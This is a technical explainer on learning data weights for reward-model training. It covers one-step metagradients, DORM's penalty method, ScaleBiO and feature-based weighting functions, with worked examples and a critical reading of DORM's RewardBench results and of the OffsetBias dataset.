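A reward model has no such formula for θ*, so every trial set of weights would need its own training run. In *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026) group the alternatives by what they need from the inner problem. Implicit differentiation needs second derivatives of the training loss. Unrolling differentiates through the training steps, so it needs access to all of them. Penalty methods need only ordinary gradients, and zeroth-order methods need only values of the loss. Their own method needs none of these. It changes one weight at a time and compares the resulting model with the previous one. This is close to training with and without a pair, and it also requires many models. Each update takes about one extra trained model per weight, which may be practical for five datasets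 but not for 155,577 pairs.

### The one-step rule

Ren and colleagues avoid the nested loops by looking only one training step ahead. Their rule takes three lines to derive.

1. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on item i at the current parameters. A training step of size s with weights w moves the parameters to θ′ = θ − s Σ w_i g_i.
2. By the chain rule, the derivative of the validation loss at θ′ with respect to w_i is −s (g_val · g_i), where g_val is the gradient of the validation loss.
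3. To lower the validation loss, w_i should therefore change in proportion to the dot product g_val · g_i.

The dot product is positive when training on item i moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the validation loss. Ren and colleagues recompute it for every batch. They start all the weights at zero, take one step, set any negative weights to zero, and rescale the rest to add up to 1.

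Gradients with two components are enough to show what the rule does, although real gradients have one component per model parameter. Suppose the validation gradient is (1, 0.2). The table gives the dot products for four invented datasets and the weights that three update rules would produce from them. The gradual rule starts from a weight of 1 and adds 0.1 times the dot product. The sign-only rule also starts from 1 but adds or subtracts a fixed 0.1, depending on the sign of the dot product.

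| Dataset | Gradient | Dot product | Ren's weight | Gradual rule | Sign-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | (0.8, 0.1) | +0.82 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.1 |
| Mislabelled | (−0.5, 0.3) | −0.44 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| Correct, teaches a skill that the validation set does not test | (0.1, −0.9) | −0.08 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Correct, no effect on the validation loss | (0.1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The correct dataset with a dot product of −0.08 could contain pairs on Faroese grammar, while the validation set consists of English chat and mathematics. All three rules reduce the dataset's weight. The calculation is right, since a step on these pairs would slightly raise the validation loss, but the validation set has no examples that could measure the benefit of training on them.

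How much weight the Faroese dataset loses depends on the update rule. The gradual rule lowers its weight by 0.01 and the mislabelled dataset's by 0.04. The sign-only rule lowers both weights equally, and Ren's rule excludes both datasets from the batch. Ren's rule also excludes the dataset with a dot product of exactly zero, because its weights start at zero and only a positive dot product can raise them. The other two rules keep a dataset until there is evidence against it.

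For a reward model, the dot product splits into parts that have a direct reading. In terms of the pull σ(−m) and the bracket in the Bradley-Terry gradient, the dot product between training pair i and validation pair j is

σ(−m_i) × σ(−m_j) × (bracket_i · bracket_j).

Only the last factor can separate the mislabelled leap-year pair from the correctly labelled warfarin pair, because their margins are equal. If the validation set contains other calendar facts, the wrong leap-year label should point away from them and lose weight. If it contains other cases where a short warning is preferred to polished bad advice, the warfarin label should gain weight. If the preferred answer in every validation pair is thorough and well formatted, the warfarin label may point away from them and lose weight despite being correct.

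The middle factor sets how much each validation pair counts. A pair with a margin of −1.5 counts about 17 times as much as one the model ranks correctly with a margin of 3. As training proceeds, the pairs the model still gets wrong increasingly determine the weights. Some of them may be the hard, valid cases a developer wants to protect, and others may be labelling errors in the validation set.

Ren and colleagues derive that in each layer of a network, the dot product is the similarity between the inputs the layer receives from the two examples, multiplied by the similarity between their gradients. A training pair whose inputs resemble nothing in the validation set therefore gets a dot product close to zero, whether its label is right or wrong.

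The rule settles a conflict between older heuristics. Ren and colleagues point out that methods for noisy labels favour examples with a small loss, which are more likely to be clean, while methods for rare classes favour examples with a large loss, which are more likely to be rare. The two contradict each other when data is both noisy and unbalanced, and they call the problem "inherently ill-defined" without a trusted validation set. They also prove that the validation loss never rises during training if the steps are small enough, but this guarantee does not cover performance on cases outside the validation set. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

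### The penalty method and its second model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, learn data weights for reward models with a first-order penalty method. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleBiO*, had already applied the same technique to the fine-tuning of language models. The method keeps two copies of the model. The main model θ learns from the weighted training data and the validation data, while the second model u learns from the weighted training data alone. DORM adds a prior weight w0 for each item, which it computes from the reward model's uncertainty and its disagreement with the label. The quantity to minimise over θ and w is

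L_val(θ) + α [Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ) − Σ w_i ℓ_i(u)] + β Σ (w_i − w0_i)².

The bracketed term measures how much worse θ fits the weighted training data than u does. It is zero when θ also solves the inner problem, so the requirement that θ result from training on the weighted data becomes a penalty with coefficient α. The last term penalizes moving the weights away from the prior. Training repeats four steps.

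1. Draw a batch of training data and a batch of validation data.
2. Update u to lower the weighted training loss.
3. Update θ to lower the validation loss plus α times the weighted training loss.
4. Move each weight against its derivative, which is α (ℓ_i(θ) − ℓ_i(u)) + 2β (w_i − w0_i).

The gap for item i is ℓ_i(θ) − ℓ_i(u). Because the validation data influences θ but not u, a positive gap means that learning the validation data has made the model worse on item i, so the item loses weight. A negative gap means that the model has improved on the item, so the item gains weight.

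We can check this with the one-parameter model. With both weights at 1 and α = 10, u settles at 0 and θ at 0.038, a small shift towards the validation optimum of 0.8. The gap is −0.037 for dataset A and +0.039 for dataset B. Multiplying by α gives −0.37 and +0.39, close to the exact derivatives of −0.4 and +0.4. With α = 100, the multiplied gaps are within 0.003 of the exact values. But θ is then so close to u that the gaps themselves shrink to about 0.004, and multiplying them by 100 also magnifies any random error in measuring them.

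A weight comes to rest where the two terms in step 4 cancel:

w_i = w0_i − α × gap_i / (2β).

DORM uses α = 10 and β = 1, so the weight ends below the prior by five times the gap. A hypothetical gap of 0.02 would lower it by 0.1. With five datasets that each start at a weight of 0.2, that gap would halve a dataset's weight, and a gap of 0.04 would bring it to zero. A small increase in error can produce a gap of 0.02. DORM's reward model predicts ratings from 0 to 4 with a squared-error loss, so if its error on an item grows from 0.50 to 0.52, the loss rises by about 0.02. The formula treats the gap as fixed, although it shifts during training as the weights change.

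The correct dataset on an untested skill is no safer here than under the one-step rule. Learning the validation data moves θ slightly away from values that fit this dataset, so the gap becomes positive and the dataset's weight settles below the prior. The strength of the prior's pull, β, limits how far the weight falls.

Because of step 3, the main model trains directly on the validation pairs, so they are held out only from u. A fair comparison has to give the baseline the same pairs as ordinary training data, as DORM does. If θ fits the validation pairs almost perfectly, their gradient disappears, θ and u have the same objective, and the gaps tend towards zero. The prior then pulls the weights back to their initial values.

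ScaleBiO proves that the error from using a finite α shrinks in proportion to 1/α, but only if the training loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl with a single lowest point. *A Tale of Two Problems* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) explains that this assumption guarantees a unique solution to the inner problem and a well-defined derivative. It relaxes the assumption to ordinary convexity, which allows flat regions at the bottom. A deep reward model's training loss satisfies neither condition.

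The method's main practical advantage is that it scales to large models. Among the bilevel methods that Pan and colleagues compare in *ScaleBiO*, the largest earlier model had 1.5 billion parameters, while theirs had 32 billion and ran on eight GPUs. DORM's 12-billion-parameter reward model took about 3.5 hours per pass over the data, against 2.4 hours for ordinary training. *ScaleBiO* also reports a small denoising test that used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, with 1,000 clean examples as one source, 9,000 corrupted examples as another, and 1,000 clean examples for validation. The corrupted source ended with almost no weight. This was an easy case, because every corrupted response was a single full stop and the clean and corrupted examples were already in separate sources.

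Zhang, Oh and colleagues also allow for several validation objectives at once, such as helpfulness and toxicity, and test their method on data weighting for reward models. The developer assigns each objective an importance, and the algorithm then minimises the worst of them. This could help the Faroese pairs. A second validation set on Faroese grammar might have the gradient (0, −1), whose dot product with the dataset's gradient (0.1, −0.9) is +0.9. But the developer has to know in advance that the skill matters and collect the pairs to test it.

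### Metagradients through many training steps

An example can do harm at one step and good by the end of training, or the reverse. To see why, follow the effect of a slight increase in w_i through a training run. Each step in which item i appears adds a push of −s g_i to the parameters. Every later step then alters the displacement that earlier pushes have left, because the model now computes its gradients from a slightly different position. In symbols, if d_t is the derivative of the parameters at step t with respect to w_i, then

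d_{t+1} = (I − s H_t) d_t − s g_i,

where I is the identity matrix and H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. The last term appears only when item i is in the batch. At the end of the run, the dot product of g_val with the accumulated d gives the metagradient. The one-step rule keeps the last term and leaves out everything that (I − s H_t) does to it.

The omitted factor can change the sign of the score. The untested-skill dataset, for example, has a gradient of (0.1, −0.9) and a one-step score of −0.08. Suppose the rest of the training data undoes a tenth of any displacement along the second coordinate at each step but doesn't affect the first coordinate. After 20 more steps, 12% of the push along the second coordinate remains. If the validation gradient is still (1, 0.2), the score is 0.1 − 0.18 × 0.12 = +0.08. Most of the dataset's harm has faded by then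 but its small benefit has lasted, so over 21 steps it should get more weight.

Driss and colleagues compute exact metagradients through long stretches of training. They split a run of T steps into K segments and repeat the same procedure for each one.

1. Compute the current weights.
2. Train the model for T/K steps, starting from where the previous segment ended.
3. Differentiate the validation loss at the end of the segment with respect to the weights, through all T/K steps.
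4. Update the weights and go on to the next segment.

After K segments, the model returns to its initial parameters and a new run begins with the current example weights. With K = 1, the metagradient covers the entire run, but the weights change only once per run. With K = 10, they change ten times for the same amount of training, and each metagradient covers a tenth of the run. With 30,000 pairs in batches of 128, a run has 234 steps, so segments are about 23 steps long at K = 10 and one step long at K = 234.

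Driss and colleagues use 1, 10 or 20 segments depending on the experiment. They report that raising K towards T "significantly harms" performance and suggest that this may partly explain earlier negative results with learned weights. Ren and colleagues had earlier warned that their one-step look-ahead might be too conservative about the learning rate. Driss and colleagues' comparison is better evidence than a comparison between separate papers because it holds the rest of the method constant. However, it covers only one family of reward models and doesn't identify which kinds of pairs the single-step version got wrong.

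The choice of optimiser also affects which values the weights can reach. For several experiments, Driss and colleagues used SignSGD, a sign-only rule like the one in the table, with a step of 0.1. Each training run goes through the data once, so a pair appears in only one segment and its weight gets one update per run. Starting from 1, a weight can fall no lower than 0.5 after five runs and needs at least ten to reach zero. If a pair raises the validation loss slightly at every update, its weight falls as fast as that of a pair that raises it a lot.

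Metagradients have another advantage for hard examples. The calculation uses only the gradient of the validation measure at the end of the segment, so the measure can be any differentiable function of the model's parameters, even one too slow or too noisy to train on directly. Driss and colleagues used this to optimise the ranking of language models rather than the loss on pairs. In principle, a developer could also add a term to the measure for a chosen set of misleading pairs.

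### One weight per dataset, per pair or per feature

The same derivatives can feed weights at several levels of detail. The table compares the main options.

| What gets a weight | Numbers to learn | Can it separate two pairs in the same dataset? | Does it extend to new data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dataset (ScaleBiO, DORM) | One per dataset, five in DORM | No | Only to more data from the same source |
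| Each pair (Ren and colleagues, Driss and colleagues) | One per pair, up to 155,577 | Yes | No |
| Each value of the loss (Meta-Weight-Net) | Parameters of a small network | Only if their losses differ | Yes |
| Each combination of text features (Driss and colleagues) | 4,609 | Only if their features differ | Yes |

DORM's formulas give every training example its own weight, but in practice DORM assigned weights to whole datasets to save computation, and it lists this among the method's limitations. A shared weight depends on the sum of its pairs' dot products with the validation gradient. In the earlier example, ten pairs have a margin of −1.5, of which six are mislabelled and four are misleading but correct. If each mislabelled pair has a dot product of −0.44 and each misleading pair has +0.3, individual weights would fall for the mislabelled pairs and rise for the misleading ones. A weight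 shared by all ten would fall, because the sum is 6 × (−0.44) + 4 × 0.3 = −1.44. With five more misleading pairs like these, the sum would turn positive, and the mislabelled pairs would gain weight too.

ScaleBiO also requires its dataset weights to add up to 1. It computes them with a softmax, which turns one unrestricted number per dataset into a positive share. If three datasets each have a one-third share, raising one dataset's number by 1 lifts its share to 58% and lowers the other two to 21% each, even if the evidence about those two has not changed. A dataset's share can therefore fall because its data is bad or only because another dataset is better.

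Using few weights also helps because a validation set of a few thousand pairs can determine five weights fairly well, but can't determine 155,577 as well. With that many, some weights will rise because they happen to suit particular validation pairs. Driss and colleagues saw signs of this in several runs, where the loss on held-out test pairs stopped improving while the validation loss kept falling. Learning a weight for each pair also takes more compute. With 77,000 pairs and a reward model of half a billion parameters, the method needed 58.3 GPU-hours to beat the best result from less compute-intensive alternatives. It also learns weights only for the pairs used in the optimisation, so new pairs have none.

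A weighting function solves the last problem by computing each weight from properties of the example. *Meta-Weight-Net* (2019) uses only the example's current training loss. *CMW-Net* (2022) describes the design as a small neural network that maps the loss to a weight and is fitted by bilevel optimisation on a small set with clean labels and balanced classes. The network can reproduce many hand-designed schemes, from favouring low losses to favouring high ones, depending on the validation data. But it gives equal weights to equal losses, so it can't separate the leap-year pair from the warfarin pair unless training changes their losses by different amounts.

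Driss and colleagues use richer inputs. A fixed text-embedding model turns the prompt and each of the two responses into a list of 1,536 numbers, and the weight is a smooth, positive function of a weighted sum of all 4,608 plus a constant. This takes 4,609 parameters, regardless of the dataset's size. The function can learn to give less weight to pairs on some topics or in some styles, but it has limited ability to check a label. If the order of the two responses doesn't depend on the label, a pair gets the same weight whether its label is right or flipped. If the winner always comes first, the weight can depend on the label, but the prompt, winner and loser each contribute to the sum separately. The function could then discount pairs won by long answers, but it couldn't detect that "365" is wrong for the particular question in the prompt.

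The function's advantage is that a developer can learn it on a sample, apply it to pairs that arrive later, and train a larger model on the weighted data. Driss and colleagues found that a function fitted on 50,000 pairs with the smallest model still helped on a pool three times as large and with a model 14 times the size. Any mistake the function makes about hard pairs would carry over to new data and larger models just as easily.

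*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the training data of foundation models in general. It uses metagradients to learn a function that estimates the value of training on any given data point, with the goal of making training more efficient on held-out data, and then filters the data by these estimates. The filter made training significantly more efficient across several model sizes and datasets. But efficiency is a different target from final accuracy on difficult cases, so a hard example that helps only late in training may score badly if the estimate favors fast progress.

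### Do weights last in a large network?

A data weight changes how much a pair influences training, but a model large enough to fit every pair may end up making much the same predictions whatever the weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 pictures of each, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights shifted the predictions strongly. After 1,000 passes over the data, the share of test images classified as dogs was no longer clearly related to the weights. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed, slightly more than the 78% agreement between networks that differed only in their random starting point. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to detect paraphrases.

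This can happen because, under the Bradley-Terry loss, a low weight slows the fitting of a pair but doesn't prevent it. If the model can fit a pair without disturbing any others, the pair's margin m grows at a rate proportional to w × σ(−m), where w is its weight. Solving that equation shows that m + e^m rises in proportion to w × t, where t is the training time, so a tenth of the weight means ten times the training time. A pair that starts at a margin of −1.5 and takes 2.3 units of time to reach zero with a weight of 1 takes 23 units with a weight of 0.1. Only a weight of exactly zero prevents the model from fitting the label, and the smooth function that Driss and colleagues use for text features never reaches zero.

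This holds for pairs with one recorded label. If a pair has conflicting labels, the ratio of their weights still affects the final score gap, as in the theorem by Qu and colleagues.

Byrd and Lipton restored part of the example weights' effect with two forms of regularisation: an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help. They found the L2 result awkward because the influence of an example's weight then depends on a setting that seems to have nothing to do with data quality. A weight of 0.3 can therefore have different effects in different training setups.

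Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain mathematically why the effect of weights fades, based on the solutions that gradient descent tends towards. They extend the analysis to weights that change during training. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that when training stops after a finite number of steps, weights can still affect how well a model generalises, by changing the margins and bringing the training data closer to the target distribution.

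Reward models mostly train for few enough passes over the data that the weights still matter. Driss and colleagues make one pass, and DORM makes up to three with mild regularisation, compared with 1,000 in the image experiments. But if a developer reuses weights learned in a single pass for a run of many passes, the model will have time to fit both the wrong labels that the weights suppressed and the correct labels on hard pairs that they suppressed by mistake.

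## What happened when whole datasets were weighted?

DORM, the penalty method that keeps two copies of the reward model, gives one weight to each dataset in the training pool. Zhang and colleagues tested it on five datasets and report that it raised a reward model's average score on RewardBench from 85.3% to 90.2%. In the run whose weights they plotted, the weight of OpenAssistant2 fell by about 45% and that of OffsetBias by about 60%. They conclude that these datasets are noisy. That is doubtful for OffsetBias, because its makers deliberately filled it with misleading pairs.

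### Five datasets in one reward model

Zhang and colleagues built their reward model from Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct, a language model with 12 billion parameters. They trained it on two mixes of the same sources, one smaller and one larger.

| Dataset | Content | Ratings per response | Responses, smaller mix | Responses, larger mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Answers to prompts that ChatGPT users shared, rated by people | 5 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
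| OpenAssistant2 | Conversations with an assistant, rated by people | 4 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Magpie (Qwen version) | Prompts and answers written by a language model | 1 | 10,000 | 32,000 |
| OffsetBias | Pairs in which the worse response looks better | 1 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| WildGuard | Safety prompts, many of them adversarial | 1 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Total | | 12 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

The counts seem to refer to single responses, not pairs. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports 10,681 prompts with two rated responses each, and OffsetBias has only 8,504 pairs. The "50k preference data samples" that Zhang and colleagues advertise are therefore probably about 25,000 pairs.

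Because DORM's reward model predicts ratings from 0 to 4, Zhang and colleagues converted all labels to that scale. In a dataset that records only a winner and a loser, the winner gets 4 and the loser gets 0. They also gave each dataset's rating types their own outputs, 12 in total. To compare two responses on RewardBench, they sum each response's 12 outputs using mixing coefficients chosen by searching on the validation set.

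The validation set is thus used to set the data weights, train the main model directly, and determine how the outputs combine into one score. Zhang and colleagues list a validation set of 700, 1,000 or 2,000 examples for every dataset, and their experiments use totals of 3,500, 5,000 and 10,000, exactly five times the listed sizes. The validation set was therefore apparently sampled equally from the five training sources. If so, its labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels.

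### A prior weight from uncertainty and disagreement

Before the bilevel stage, DORM computes a prior weight for each response from the reward model's predictions. It runs the model N times with dropout on, so each pass uses a different random subset of the network's units, and calculates two quantities from the N predicted ratings.

1. The uncertainty u is the variance of the predictions.
2. The disagreement q is the distance between the label and the average prediction, divided by the gap between the highest and the lowest prediction.

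The prior weight is

w0 = exp(u − γq),

where γ sets how strongly disagreement counts. Zhang and colleagues reason that a response on which the model is unsure can teach it something, while a label far from a confident prediction is probably wrong.

The table applies the formula to invented predictions from five passes, with γ = 1.

| Response | Predictions | Label | u | q | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
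| Model unsure, label close | 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| Model confident, label close | 2.2, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.8 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| "365" days in a leap year, wrongly labelled best | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | 4 | 0.04 | 5.00 | 0.007 |
| One-line warfarin warning, correctly labelled best | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | 4 | 0.04 | 5.00 | 0.007 |

The label is half a point from the average prediction in both top rows, but the weights differ by a factor of almost three. A wider spread of predictions raises u and shrinks q, and both changes increase the weight. The formula can't distinguish the bottom rows, because u and q depend only on the predictions and the label. If a reward model confidently underrates the warning about ibuprofen and warfarin, the warning's correct label will get almost no weight.

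The value of q also depends on N. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the gap between the highest and the lowest is about 60% wider with 20 passes than with five, so q is 38% smaller for the same response. Zhang and colleagues report neither N nor γ, so their prior weights are hard to reproduce.

The paper also describes the use of the prior inconsistently. In the introduction and overview, DORM starts from the prior weights and then penalises movement away from them, but in the implementation details the weights start out uniform. The paper doesn't explain how prior weights computed for single samples became the per-dataset weights that DORM used in practice. Presumably each dataset received some average of its samples' prior weights.

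### What the prior and the bilevel stage added

Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of the training, using 50,000 training examples and 3,500 validation examples. The versions without a bilevel stage used the validation examples as ordinary training data. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, and its overall score is the average of the scores in four categories.

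| Training | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, equal weights | 85.3 | 90.7 | 72.8 | 91.1 | 86.7 |
| Prior alone | 86.4 | 91.9 | 77.0 | 91.6 | 85.2 |
| Bilevel stage without the prior | 89.1 | 93.2 | 81.3 | 92.2 | 89.8 |
| Full DORM | 90.2 | 94.7 | 84.8 | 92.9 | 88.5 |

Most of the gain came from the bilevel stage, which added 3.8 points alone, while the prior alone added 1.1. The prior's contribution also depends on how uncertainty is measured. An ensemble, which compares several separately trained models, gave 86.1, and a sigmoid-based method gave 85.2, slightly worse than plain training. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences of about a point could be chance.

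Most of the improvement came from Chat Hard, which rose by 12 points and accounts for 3.0 of the 4.9 points gained in the average. This category has only 456 pairs, many of them adversarial, with a worse response that looks good on the surface. DORM therefore improved the reward model on a standard test of misleading pairs, which is evidence against the worry that weighting harms performance on such pairs.

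But the ablation doesn't show that the weights caused the gain. In the bilevel versions, the main model also trains on a separate validation batch at every step. If the validation and training batches are the same size, the model goes through the 3,500 validation examples about 14 times for each pass over the 50,000 training examples. Plain training uses them once per pass. Zhang and colleagues did not run a control that kept the extra training on validation data but froze the dataset weights, which would have separated the effect of the weights from that of the extra training.

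Their experiment on validation size has the same problem. The table shows average RewardBench scores.

| Validation examples | 50,000 training examples | 100,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| 5,000 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| 10,000 | 91.5 | 92.1 |

Adding 6,500 validation examples to the smaller mix helped as much as adding 50,000 training examples. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger validation set giving a more reliable signal for the weights, which may be right. But with the larger validation set, the bilevel stage without the prior gained only 0.3 points (89.1 to 89.4), the same as plain training (85.3 to 85.6). If a better signal were the whole explanation, the version without the prior should have gained more than plain training did.

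The safety and reasoning columns also seem to be swapped between experiments. For the same full DORM run, the ablation has 88.5 for safety and 92.9 for reasoning, while the experiment on validation size has the reverse. The same reversal affects the run with 5,000 validation examples and the comparison of uncertainty measures. The overall averages are unaffected, but the safety gain from 92.9 to 95.3 that Zhang and colleagues attribute to larger validation sets is probably a gain in reasoning.

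### Cost and comparison with other reward models

Three passes with DORM took about 166 GPU-hours, compared with about 115 for plain training at the rate Zhang and colleagues report. DORM also has to keep its second model in memory. With 10,000 validation examples, DORM raised the score from 85.6 to 91.5.

DORM scored 90.5 with 5,000 validation examples. That is about the same as ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored 90.4 after training on 585,400 examples, and InternLM2-20B-Reward, which scored 90.2 after training on 2.4 million. The claim of data efficiency is weaker against URM, another 8-billion-parameter model, which reached 89.9 with 20,000 examples and no learned data weights.

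Scores on RewardBench can also be inflated if its prompts appear in the training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, describe an overlap of about 5,000 prompts between the benchmark and one Magpie dataset, possibly because the language model that wrote the Magpie prompts had trained on the benchmark's. Zhang and colleagues left out baselines with known overlap, but they report no check of their own Magpie data, which comes from a different language model. The effect may be small, since Liu and colleagues' two reward models scored about half a point higher after the matching pairs were removed.

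### The effect on a language model

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a better reward model leads to a better language model. Using UltraFeedback, they gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model ordinary fine-tuning on 20,000 examples and had each reward model label the same 40,000 examples for DPO. A separate reward model then compared the resulting language models' answers on a test set of 4,000.

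The language model trained on DORM's labels won 61.2% of comparisons against the one trained on labels from the plain reward model. It won 58.4% against the version with prior weights only and 56.9% against the bilevel version without the prior. It won between 53.2% and 54.9% against URM, InternLM2 and ArmoRM. With 4,000 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 0.8 points, so even the smallest lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

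However, the judge in this test was much less accurate on misleading pairs. It scored 98.3% on RewardBench's Chat category but 65.8% on Chat Hard, where DORM's own reward model scored 83.4%. If DORM had taught the language model to prefer short, correct answers over polished wrong ones, the judge would often have counted those correct answers as losses. The win rates therefore suggest that DORM improved ordinary answers, but they are poor evidence about hard cases.

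### Adding wrong labels on purpose

The most direct test of noise used a smaller reward model with 3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues flipped 0, 5,000 or 10,000 of the 50,000 training labels and gave DORM a clean validation set of 10,000 examples. Plain training used all 60,000 examples.

| Flipped labels | Plain training, average | DORM, average | DORM's lead | Plain training, Chat Hard | DORM, Chat Hard |
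|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 2.7 | 41.1 | 43.4 |
| 5,000 | 64.1 | 67.3 | 3.2 | 37.9 | 39.8 |
| 10,000 | 62.0 | 65.6 | 3.6 | 37.2 | 39.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DORM is more robust to noise, though flipping 10,000 labels widened its lead over plain training only from 2.7 points to 3.6. DORM lost 3.9 points and plain training lost 4.8, so DORM avoided less than a fifth of the loss.

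Dataset weights could hardly have done more, because the random flips affected every dataset at about the same rate. With 10,000 flips, roughly 20% of the labels in each dataset were wrong, so lowering a dataset's weight reduced the influence of its correct and flipped labels in the same proportion. A fairer test would corrupt one source and leave the others clean, as ScaleBiO did in its small denoising experiment. A method that weights each pair separately would also have had a chance to find the random flips.

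All six Chat Hard scores were between 37% and 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. These small reward models preferred the worse response on most of the hard chat pairs, even without added noise. When a model disagreed with a label on these pairs, the model was usually wrong, which is the opposite of what DORM's prior assumes.

### How the weights moved

Zhang and colleagues plotted the average weight of each dataset over about 600 training steps.

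| Dataset | Starting weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Magpie | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| WildGuard | about 0.24 | about 0.24 |
| OpenAssistant2 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| OffsetBias | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The weights add up to about 1 at both the start and end of training, so they seem to be shares of a fixed total, although the published algorithm has no step that rescales them. If so, a dataset can lose weight merely because another gains, as in ScaleBiO. The starting weights also differ from the uniform value of 0.2, which suggests that the prior had already ranked OffsetBias and OpenAssistant2 last before the validation set had any influence.

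The weights described as final may also come from partway through training. With 16 processors and four examples on each, one pass over 50,000 examples takes about 780 steps, so the plot appears to cover less than one of the three passes.

The changes in training loss behind these curves could be tiny. If rescaling plays no part, the penalty method's formula implies that a gap of 0.02 between the two models' losses is enough to cause a fall of 0.10, like the one for OffsetBias.

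Independent evidence supports the low weight for OpenAssistant2. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on HelpSteer2 and on the earlier Open Assistant data, and the models scored 88.8 and 79.1 on RewardBench, respectively. They tied on Chat (91.3 each) and nearly tied on Reasoning (90.7 and 89.9), but the Open Assistant model fell behind on Chat Hard (59.2 against 80.3) and Safety (76.0 against 92.8). Widespread wrong labels would probably have hurt ordinary chat as well, so the dataset may instead lack hard chat and safety examples. A low weight would make sense in either case, but "noisy" would be the wrong description if the dataset lacks those examples.

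HelpSteer2's high weight also fits what is known about its labels. Wang and colleagues discarded about half the annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.47 initially to 0.79 in the final dataset. They also dropped responses whose ratings stayed more than two points apart, which removed about 10% of the samples. Presumably, careless ratings caused some of these gaps and real disagreement caused others.

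### What OffsetBias contains

DORM's paper lists OffsetBias as human-annotated, but language models produced most of it. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) set out to correct the biases of judge models, which are language models that choose the better of two responses. They identified six biases, including preferences for longer responses, specific-looking details such as invented statistics, and familiar facts that don't answer the question. Their dataset pairs a plain good response with a bad one that has the qualities judges overrate. They took the instructions from existing datasets and used two methods to produce the bad responses.

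1. For 3,062 pairs, GPT-4 rewrote the instruction into a similar but different one and answered the new version. This answer, usually more detailed, became the bad response to the original instruction. The good response came from a weaker model or an existing dataset.
2. For 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a wrong fact or a missing part. In one example from the prompts, a fluent description of the kookaburra calls it native to Korea. The good response came from an existing dataset.

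GPT-4 then checked that the rewritten instructions differed and that the flawed answers were wrong. Finally, Park and colleagues discarded every pair that both GPT-3.5 and a judge model they had trained on 268,000 human preferences judged correctly. Together, the checks and this difficulty filter removed about 60% of the generated pairs.

Adding the remaining 8,504 pairs to the training data made models better. Park and colleagues trained two judge models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one on the human preferences alone and one with OffsetBias added. Average accuracy on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse response looks good, was 63.7% without OffsetBias and 76.3% with it. Agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench, another test, rose from 73.7% to 77.9%.

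They also added OffsetBias to an existing reward model, with these results on RewardBench.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| With OffsetBias | 97.2 | 80.7 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 89.8 |

Part of the reward model's gain may come from parameter averaging. Park and colleagues trained an intermediate model on OffsetBias plus a sample of the original model's data, then averaged its parameters with those of the original. They did not try the same averaging with a model trained on the sample alone. The gain may also reflect overlap with the benchmark, because RewardBench takes some of its pairs from LLMBar, and the first recipe adapts a method used to build one of LLMBar's subsets. When Park and colleagues left out the pairs from that recipe, the judge model's accuracy on LLMBar fell from 81.4%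 to 67.2%, while its accuracy on MT-Bench barely changed. Leaving out the pairs with deliberate flaws lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points on all three of their tests, so the benefit of these pairs was more general.

OffsetBias also did some harm. Besides the small loss on ordinary chat, the reward model's accuracy on the familiar-knowledge cases in Park and colleagues' own benchmark fell from 11 of 12 to 7 of 12. They warn that a collection of counter-examples creates the opposite bias, and that developers should use it only alongside other preference data. OffsetBias could therefore deserve a lower weight than HelpSteer2 even if all its labels are correct.

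### Why a useful dataset could lose weight

The simplest explanation, which Zhang and colleagues give, is that OffsetBias has many wrong labels. Park and colleagues' method of building the dataset could have produced some. Suppose GPT-4 generates 1,000 pairs, and in 50 of them the supposedly flawed answer is the better one. Suppose both filter models agree with the label on 60% of the correctly labelled pairs but only 10% of the wrongly labelled ones. Removing the pairs they agree on leaves 380 correct and 45 wrong labels, so the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to nearly 11%. Any filter that keeps the pairs models get wrong will concentrate labelling errors. But most of the labels can't be wrong, because OffsetBias improved Park and colleagues' judge model on every benchmark.

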